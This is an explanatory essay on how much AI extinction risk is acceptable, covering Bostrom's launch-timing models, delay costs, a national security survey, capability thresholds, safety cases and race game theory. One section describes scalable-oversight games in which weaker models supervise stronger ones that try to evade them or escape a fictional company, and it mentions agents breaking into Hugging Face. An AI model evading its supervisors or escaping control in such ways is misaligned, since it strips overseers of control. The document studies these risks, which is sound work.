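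Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal in badness to the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he admits that many people wouldn't. Growiec and Prettner give a reason to consider the chance of extinction worse, which is that survivors can have children and replace the people who died, while extinction is permanent. They also warn that their formula uses one number for both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk they would accept, though nobody knows how closely the two are related.

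### What a year's delay costs

So far this section has compared building AI with never building it, but most people who want to slow down would accept advanced AI later if it were safer. For them, the question is whether the reduction in risk is worth the wait.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is around 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI could have saved them, a year's delay costs them that chance. If *d* is the share who die during the year and the delay cuts the risk of extinction from *p* to *p* − Δ, a person's chance of reaching a good future rises if

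(1 − *d*) × (1 − *p* + Δ) > 1 − *p*.

When *p* is small, this means Δ must be larger than about *d*. For people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. It would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 10% to 9%, but not from 2% to 1.8%.

The answer depends heavily on a person's age and health. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year would need a reduction of nearly ten percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is about 0.07%, would need a reduction of less than 0.1 percentage points.

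### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make existential risk a serious academic subject, so he surprised many of his readers when he argued for building superintelligence fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will kill them without it. He is answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, by pointing out that everyone will die without it too.

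He considers only people who are already alive, and gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeds, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The break-even risk of extinction is then

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This limit depends almost entirely on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. If it added only the ten years that LEAP's median expert expects Americans to gain from rapid progress, the limit would be 20%, which is still very high but far below 97%.

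Bostrom then considers delaying the launch. In his basic model, people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining extinction risk each year. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but fewer people live to see it. The table gives the best delay for some of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
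|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when safety research makes fairly slow progress. People don't need to wait long if the research works very quickly, and they gain almost nothing by waiting if it hardly works at all. The top row follows from the assumptions, although it looks reckless, because an 80% risk that will never fall still gives people a longer expected life than no superintelligence.

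The model overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom gets the 2.5% annual death rate by dividing one by 40 years of remaining life, but only about 0.75% of people currently die each year, because most deaths come late in life. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they get older, but even an average of 1% gives almost nine years. His conclusion that delays should usually be short therefore depends quite heavily on this simplification.

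His other assumptions also change the result for this example:

- If people value next year's wellbeing 3% less than this year's, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years.
- If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch immediately.
- If each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best delay is 1.1 years, and they launch with a risk of about 18%.

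So even when Bostrom's calculations favour waiting, they can still favour launching at a risk that many people would find appalling.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom distinguishes the years before a system is ready from a final pause before its release. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so he assumes that it removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. This would remove nearly half of the risk in about 16 months. The best pause is then usually a few months to a few years. In some cases, it is worth building the system sooner so that this faster safety research can start earlier.

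He would also base the length of the pause on test results. In one example, the system takes five years to build, and safety research removes 10% of the risk in each of those years. Adding imperfect safety tests lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The benefit depends on developers being willing to wait when a system fails a test.

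Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks 70 years is enough for anyone would give more weight to young people, who might die in a catastrophe before reaching that age. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure, are the main reasons people tire of old age.

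Bostrom doesn't claim that his calculations settle what governments should do. But in *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom says he thinks Bostrom can't avoid responsibility by saying that he merely worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom chose to publish the case for people now alive first and leave future generations for later work, and a policymaker might act on it before that work appears. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that the interests of existing people could be one part of a more complex moral view, so it is worth knowing what they imply. That seems a good reason to do the calculation, but Haggstrom is right that the result is an incomplete answer to when to launch.

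He also objects that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. They may want their children to be happy or humanity to continue, and he doubts that many would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom argues that love for parents and grandparents, who need the technology soon, roughly balances love for children and grandchildren, but this doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive.

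### Counting future people

Delaying superintelligence by a few years does little harm to people not yet born, who will still benefit from it, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. If we count nine future people for every person now alive, cutting the risk by one percentage point protects ten times as many people, while the number who die waiting stays the same. The reduction needed to justify a year's delay therefore falls from 0.75 percentage points to 0.075. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is worth waiting until the risk is below 1%, which takes about three decades if the risk starts at 20%.

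If the future is large enough, deaths from old age hardly affect the answer, and the main danger of waiting is that something else may destroy humanity first. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), the best time to launch AGI is when another year of safety work would raise humanity's chance of surviving AI by no more than that year's other dangers would lower its chance of surviving until launch. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply about a 0.08% chance per year of a catastrophe from pandemics or nuclear war. The extinction risk should be lower, since some of those catastrophes would leave survivors.

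Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole. He found that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce existential risk if they persuade a selfish developer to launch a system that is still too dangerous for everyone else.

One of Jones's results seems to contradict the case for delay. When he gave the future much more weight, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption without longer lives fell from 7.1% to 3.1% at a curvature of 2. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit rose from 30% to 91%. He held the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths made the population grow faster permanently, which made the future with AI about 11 times as valuable as the one without it.

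The contradiction disappears once delay is possible. Jones compares building AI now with never building it, and in the second case future generations miss out on longer lives. If people can build it safely in 30 years, those generations get nearly all of the benefit without the early risk. Counting them is therefore a strong argument for building AI eventually, but waiting while the risk is still falling.

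### Consent and who gains

Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weakness as the comparison with a dangerous flight, because patients and passengers choose the risk for themselves. Haggstrom points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even Haggstrom thinks may be too much, so he asks for informed consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". A majority could still impose the danger on a large minority, but that would be much easier to defend than letting a few executives decide.

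Growiec and Prettner think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders or company heads, whose careers suggest an unusual willingness to take risks. Such people might accept a gamble the average person would reject, even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

The gains also may not reach everyone who bears the risk. Suppose AI raises average consumption tenfold, but a tenth of people become 91 times richer and the rest gain nothing. With a curvature of 2, average wellbeing rises only from 6 to 6.1, and the break-even risk falls from 13% to 1.6%. For the nine-tenths who gain nothing, the break-even risk is zero. The prospect of great average wealth therefore doesn't justify much risk unless there is a believable plan for sharing it.

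### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Every argument for delay assumes that the risk falls during the delay, and nobody has measured how quickly it would. Bostrom lists ways a pause could fail or backfire. Governments might pause too early, learn little, and be less willing to pause again when it would help more. Computer chips and algorithms might keep improving, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. Rivals might not wait, or a temporary pause might become permanent. If any of these increased the danger, waiting would both lead to deaths and make the eventual launch riskier.

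On the other hand, a delay that researchers use well could be worth more than the models suggest, because they might discover that a design is too dangerous to launch. The results are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, then reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best overall choice. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases.

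### Benefits from less capable AI

The models mostly compare superintelligence with a world that goes on much as before. But existing and specialised systems might provide some of the same benefits with less danger, and people would keep these benefits if they stopped frontier development. Suppose less capable AI would triple consumption and lengthen remaining life by half, while superintelligence would raise consumption tenfold and double remaining life. With a curvature of 2, wellbeing without superintelligence would be 6.67 a year for one and a half times as long, so the break-even risk is

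1 − (1.5 × 6.67)/(2 × 6.9) ≈ 28%,

about half of the 57% in the original comparison. If longer lives didn't depend on superintelligence at all, and only the extra wealth did, it would be 3.4%.

Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to be alive then. He doubts that less capable AI will lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Similar obstacles could slow cures from superintelligence, although his basic model assumes that death rates fall as soon as it launches.

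## Attempts to set an acceptable level of AI risk

Stuart Russell's proposed limit of 1 in 100 million per year is one of very few numerical limits on the risk of extinction from AI, and no government has made it law. AI companies mostly set limits on what their models can do, without saying what probability of catastrophe they would accept. The most direct attempt to find out how much risk people would tolerate is a survey of people who work on American national security.

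### What national security professionals would accept

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026 and published the results that September. Of these people, 87% serve or have served in the US government, including former under secretaries and retired generals. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and offered $150 to people who finished. They warn that the sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue.

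The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey. It isn't neutral, since it also runs the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Forecasting Research Institute helped with the questions, and two of its staff are co-authors.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release on the survey, reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. Most respondents gave lower figures, typically between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

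They also said how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading the world in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. A further 24% were too uncertain to give a limit, which leaves about 15% with limits between 1% and 5%. The question is about pursuing American leadership, so someone with a limit of 2% might still be happy for the country to build advanced AI more slowly.

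In the survey's best-known result, 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions put the risk at or above their own limit. Those 34 people were fewer than a third of the whole sample. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put both in the same range and 39% put the risk lower. People who chose the same range twice could think the risk is slightly above or slightly below their limit, so only the 45% clearly put it above. Even if the institute had chosen the 56 people at random, the margin of error on the 61% and 45% figures would be about 13 percentage points.

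People may not treat their stated limits as reasons to stop, either. About 25 people put the risk above their limit, but only 12% of respondents, or about 13 people, chose to "strongly prioritize safety" when asked how to balance it against speed, so at least a dozen of the 25 wanted something milder. Perhaps they thought American caution wouldn't lower the risk, or hadn't considered the two answers together.

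Even the strictest common answer, "below 1%", is lax by industrial standards. A 1% chance of killing 10 million people means at least 100,000 expected deaths, and is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,400 from now to 2050. Scaling the British limit for accidents that kill 50 people to 10 million deaths would give a limit of 1 in a billion per year. However, some people who answered "below 1%" may have had a much smaller number in mind, and respondents were invited to count the benefits.

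The survey's median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The press release misreported this as "33% expected that scenario to occur". Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, calling respondents "very confident" that it would happen, although the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Many respondents must think people could lose control of AI without 10 million deaths, since most gave that outcome a much lower chance. They answered just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which might have changed some minds.

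Respondents agreed far more about specific actions than about probabilities. Almost all of them (96%) said that only a human should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% wanted to ban autonomous military action. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that such "red lines", which apply regardless of the probability of harm, may be a more urgent subject than the acceptable level of risk. Red lines are much easier to write into a law or treaty because nobody has to estimate a probability to tell whether someone has crossed one. But they only cover dangers that people have anticipated. A ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches, for example, would not stop a system from escaping during training.

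### Asking the public

Surveys of the general public tend to ask how likely a catastrophe is, or how fast AI should advance, but not what probability would be acceptable. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, respondents used sliders to estimate the chance that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two and to rate how much extinction would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They then chose between accelerating AI progress, keeping the current rate, slowing down and pausing indefinitely.

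Answers like these don't show the most risk a person would accept, because someone who puts the risk at 5% and wants AI development to continue at its current pace may believe that slowing down wouldn't help.

It would be hard to measure people's limits by asking them directly. That slider only allowed whole percentages, starting at 0%, so nobody could enter a limit of 0.1% or 1 in 100 million. When Karger and his colleagues changed how they asked for extinction estimates, the answers were nearly a million times lower. If stated limits are anywhere near as sensitive to how the question is asked, a pollster could get almost any acceptable risk she wanted.

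### The Compton constant

Before the first atomic bomb test, Arthur Compton supposedly set a limit on the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to do a similar calculation. He and his co-authors define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) is an attempt to work towards measuring it.

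They start from a common plan for controlling superintelligence, in which trusted, weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. To see how well this works, they had language models play games in which one model, the "Houdini", tries to get past a supervisor, the "Guard". They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. Each model got separate scores for general ability and for skill in each role, because a model can be much more capable overall without being much better at getting past a Guard.

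The supervision can also happen in stages. A trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Adding stages makes each check easier, but every stage has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game. The table gives their predictions when the strongest model is 400 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability.

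| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor code | spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The result for debate is less reassuring than it looks, since a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time.

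According to PC Gamer, Tegmark calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. That figure is close to the failure rates in two of the games and may come from them, but those rates should not be treated as p(doom) estimates. In the wargames, a third language model decided whether the AI had escaped, and it kept reusing the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, as the person the AI tried to manipulate. More capable models playing the AI didn't escape more often. Engels and his co-authors acknowledge that a simulated escape is very different from a real one, and claim only that their method could estimate the Compton constant once researchers apply it to realistic tests.

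A more useful part of the proposal is that it takes account of how often people run the risk. If each new system has probability *p* of escaping control permanently, and developers launch one every *τ* years, the chance of still being in control after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). The time until that chance falls to one half is

*t*½ = *τ* × ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*).

If each launch carries a 1% risk, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 69 years at one launch a year, or about 17 years at four launches a year. A limit that looks strict for a single system can therefore allow a large risk across the industry, so a regulator would need to set a total limit for all developers and divide it between them.

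Tegmark wants companies to agree on a standard way to calculate the Compton constant, because comparable figures would create political pressure to make AI safer. He says it isn't enough for them to say "we feel good about it". But the constant only estimates the risk, and the paper doesn't propose a maximum, so a company could publish a figure of 20% and continue development. A decision about AI would need both an estimate and a limit, as in Compton's story. The Institute for Security and Technology uses the term differently, to mean how officials weigh the risk of losing control against the benefits of advanced AI.

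### Why companies limit capabilities

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies had increasingly defined thresholds by abilities and didn't seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The closest to such a limit was Google's 2018 promise to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, which could permit almost anything depending on who weighs them.

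A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. For example, a company might promise to protect a model more strictly against theft once it can give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. Companies can test whether a model has this ability before they release it. Estimating the probability that someone will use the model to kill a million people also requires them to know how many people would try, what else might stop them and how well the safeguards would work.

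A capability threshold doesn't measure how much risk remains. Two companies could use the same threshold and safeguards while one has ten times as many users, and so perhaps ten times the risk of misuse. Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies' thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. They want each company to define a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept, and use it to help set its capability thresholds.

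Here is how that might work for biological weapons, with invented numbers. Suppose 50 groups a year try to cause a pandemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, a total risk of about 0.05% a year. Society decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to this. If a model multiplies each group's chance of success by *k*, the added risk is

0.05% × (*k* − 1),

which reaches the limit when *k* is 3. The capability threshold is then a model that triples a group's chance of success, and researchers could look for this by comparing people who work with and without the model. If safeguards keep nine groups in ten from getting any help, *k* can rise to 21 before the added risk reaches the same limit.

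The example also shows why Koessler and her co-authors don't want a strict rule. If there are 500 groups instead of 50, the threshold without safeguards falls from 3 to 1.2, and nobody knows the number of groups that precisely. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several, giving them more weight if they become more reliable.

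They still see several advantages in writing the risk threshold down. A company that has set a limit in advance can't so easily decide, after investing heavily in a model, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It can also compare dangers and avoid spending heavily on a small one while neglecting a larger one. And it can use any safeguards that keep the risk below the limit, rather than being tied to particular ones that may turn out to be useless.

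One objection to a risk limit is that it gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which is a serious problem when the estimates are mostly judgement. Capability thresholds have a similar problem, since a company can choose easy tests or make little effort to bring out a model's full abilities. But outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check an opinion. Neither kind of threshold helps if the company abandons its commitment, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

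Whoever sets the limit also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to make companies spend, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators are the most legitimate people to make these decisions, but they encourage companies to start experimenting without waiting for regulators.

European regulators have so far largely left companies to decide how much AI risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to help companies comply with the Act, asks each developer to define its own risk tiers for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Developers must base the tiers on measurable capabilities and may add estimates of risk.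 They must also leave a safety margin, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Unlike the Seoul promises, the code requires a decision about acceptable risk, but two companies could comply with it while tolerating very different chances of catastrophe.

### Whether AI companies are replacing stricter limits

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to decide how much risk is acceptable. In established safety engineering, elected representatives, regulators and experts decide how much risk is tolerable, and engineers then have to prove that their system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using the terms of this process without following it.

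A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators often require one before they approve a system. The risk limit comes first, and the safety case is then used to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework described setting a target for its safeguards "based on a safety case", which seems to reverse this order. Other proposed safety cases for AI are meant to show that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or specifying how unlikely it has to be.

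Engineers in other fields set numerical limits on acceptable risk. A common standard grades safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows failure between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. The supervisors in the games above failed at least 48% of the time, too often for even the lowest grade. These results come only from games, but they are the kind of evidence researchers currently have about supervising stronger AI.

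Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person. AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a system with a human operator's error rate could still do something no operator would do.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before further frontier training. Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism suggests judging any such proposal by whether someone other than the developer has first decided how much risk the safety case must rule out.

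The usual objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough for it to mean much. Scribner writes that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds" of AI killing off humanity, and Koessler and her co-authors call current risk estimates highly unreliable. If a company were told to keep the yearly risk below 1 in a million, nobody could verify whether it had complied.

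This reply is much weaker for AI with a defined job. If an army wants a model to help choose targets, or a power company wants one to run part of its grid, engineers can list the ways it might fail and test how often it does. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with such uses, and there seems little reason to hold AI to a lower standard than the equipment it replaces. The reply is stronger for general-purpose models, and Khlaaf and Myers West's argument partly supports it. They say nobody can assess a system's safety "in the abstract", without a specific use, but a company about to train a new model doesn't know everything people will use it for.

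Still, it doesn't follow that training should go ahead. Under the ordinary rules for safety cases, an operator who can't show that a plant is safe enough doesn't get permission to run it, even if the reason is that nobody knows how to measure the danger. Applying that rule to frontier training would probably stop it for now. Koessler and her co-authors instead let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, which allows development to continue while the estimates are poor. The two approaches differ mainly in whether the developer or the people who want to stop development must prove their case when the risk is unknown.

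## How the estimates bear on racing or slowing down

A developer that can't show its next system is safe could decide not to train it, but someone else might then build a similar system with less care. The developer could instead race, meaning develop faster than it would if no rival were close. For a worried company, the better choice depends more on how much the risk differs between stopping and racing than on the overall level of p(doom).

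### Four quantities

Suppose a careful developer and one rival are both close to building superintelligence. Comparing the careful developer's options takes four quantities:

- *a* is the risk of existential catastrophe if the careful developer gets there first without hurrying.
- *b* is the risk if the rival gets there first.
- *q* is the chance that the rival builds superintelligence anyway after the careful developer stops.
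- *h* is the extra risk that racing adds, because the careful developer has to skip tests and release systems sooner to stay ahead.

Racing carries a risk of *a* + *h*. A unilateral pause leaves a risk of *q* × *b*, since there is no superintelligence to fear if the rival doesn't build it either. Racing is therefore safer only if

*a* + *h* < *q* × *b*.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if one developer builds advanced AI without rushing and 15% if its rival builds it, and that the rival has a 90% chance of building it if the first developer pauses. A unilateral pause then leaves a risk of 0.90 × 15% = 13.5%, so racing looks safer unless haste adds more than 3.5 percentage points to the 10%. If both developers slowed down and used the time to bring the risk to 3%, that would be much better than either racing or pausing alone.

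These numbers are invented, but they show why two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about racing. If *b* is 11% instead of 15%, pausing carries a 9.9% risk and is slightly safer than racing, even though the careful developer's own risk is still 10%. Dividing both original risks by ten leaves the order unchanged. Racing then carries a 1% risk plus whatever haste adds, and pausing carries a 1.35% risk.

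The example also favors racing in two ways. First, a company that races may still lose. If it has a 60% chance of leading, the risk without any added by haste is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%, and haste can add only 1.5 points before pausing becomes safer. Second, a pause might change what the rival does. Once *q* falls below 67%, pausing is safer even if haste adds no risk.

Nobody has measured *h*. LEAP's forecasts for rapid and slow progress don't isolate it, because the two scenarios may differ in more than haste.

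### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why AI developers rush. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

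The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. When it is large, the most skilful team usually wins, so a team gains little by dropping precautions. When it is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable and the most reckless one wins, so they all end up taking no precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

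Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and it has now made that win more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

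or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra teams make things worse because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by gambling.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to stop the runner-up from overtaking it by being less careful about safety. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. It has no reason to do so as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to it of letting the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/*e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, and one who is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk.

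The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge usually raises the danger because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have a reason to gamble, though when enmity is very low, publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than keeping them private. Adding teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

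The model describes gradual corner-cutting quite well. Each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others, until no team would gain by lowering them further. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

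AI companies that want to slow down together need to know what the others are doing. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so its results don't show that companies should hide their progress. Armstrong and his co-authors recognise that secrecy can damage trust, and they suggest merging teams or agreeing on common aims. Their model also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the technology, so we can't use it to judge whether a mutual pause would last.

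### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, both sides would rather that neither built superintelligence, but each does better by building it whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is worthless without enforcement.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, shows that this is true only when the risk is low enough. Count a world where nobody builds as 0, winning safely as 1, losing to a safe rival as −1 and catastrophe as −*D*. If the other side has stopped and the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building alone is worth

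(1 − *p*) − *p* × *D*,

which is negative when *p* is above 1/(1 + *D*). Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should refuse to build alone at any risk above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the essay answers, claimed that p(doom) would have to be "well north of 50%" before mutual restraint made sense, but that threshold assumes catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

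Above the threshold, the race becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will stay. Similarly, each side wants to keep an agreement to pause if it expects the other to keep it, but will build if it expects the other to build.

That makes an agreement possible, but it may still take a lot of trust. The table shows how confident each side must be that the other will pause, using the essay's payoffs, in which catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

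| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no confidence is enough | no confidence is enough |
| 11% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

The last column covers the fear of losing, which drives much of the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that falling months behind could be permanent, and that any arms control agreement would therefore be very unstable. The essay replies that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That's right, but at a 20% risk this fear nearly doubles the confidence each side needs.

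The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If one government puts it at 20% and the other at 2%, the first would honour a pause but the second would have a strong incentive to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between a leader and a laggard in which the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes what is apparently the same model, and reports that in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. This pattern ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but restricting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If so, persuading a rival that the danger is real could do more to prevent such a sprint than slowing the rival down.

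If the winner's system would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever won, then winning has no value. A company that races is then making a mistake, rather than being caught in a prisoner's dilemma that punishes whoever stops first. The essay credits Katja Grace with having questioned for years whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all say AI could be hugely dangerous, can't simply arrange a mutual pause, given that they are rich, powerful and good at getting difficult things done. They would need China's leader to agree, but she doubts that they have seriously tried to persuade him.

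Some of the questions Grace raises have answers. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might prevent rivals from agreeing to stop. A simpler explanation is that the company heads see value in winning. They may accept a 10% or 20% risk because they expect enormous benefits if things go well. This is a disagreement about facts and values, which better coordination wouldn't settle.

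In a January 2026 Bloomberg interview, replayed in Shapira's *Special Report*, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He answered, "I think so". In a prisoner's dilemma, he would instead want to keep going while everyone else paused. But he can say this without consequence while nobody is offering such a deal.

### The case for continuing

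Many people who defend racing accept that AI is dangerous and think that a rival would make it more so. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single company would mainly change who leads (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). A reader of Grace's post argued that if Anthropic believes a superintelligence built by Musk's xAI would almost certainly be misaligned, it could be right to outcompete xAI even if its own carried a 50% risk. The four-quantity comparison supports this conclusion as long as xAI is more likely than not to build superintelligence anyway.

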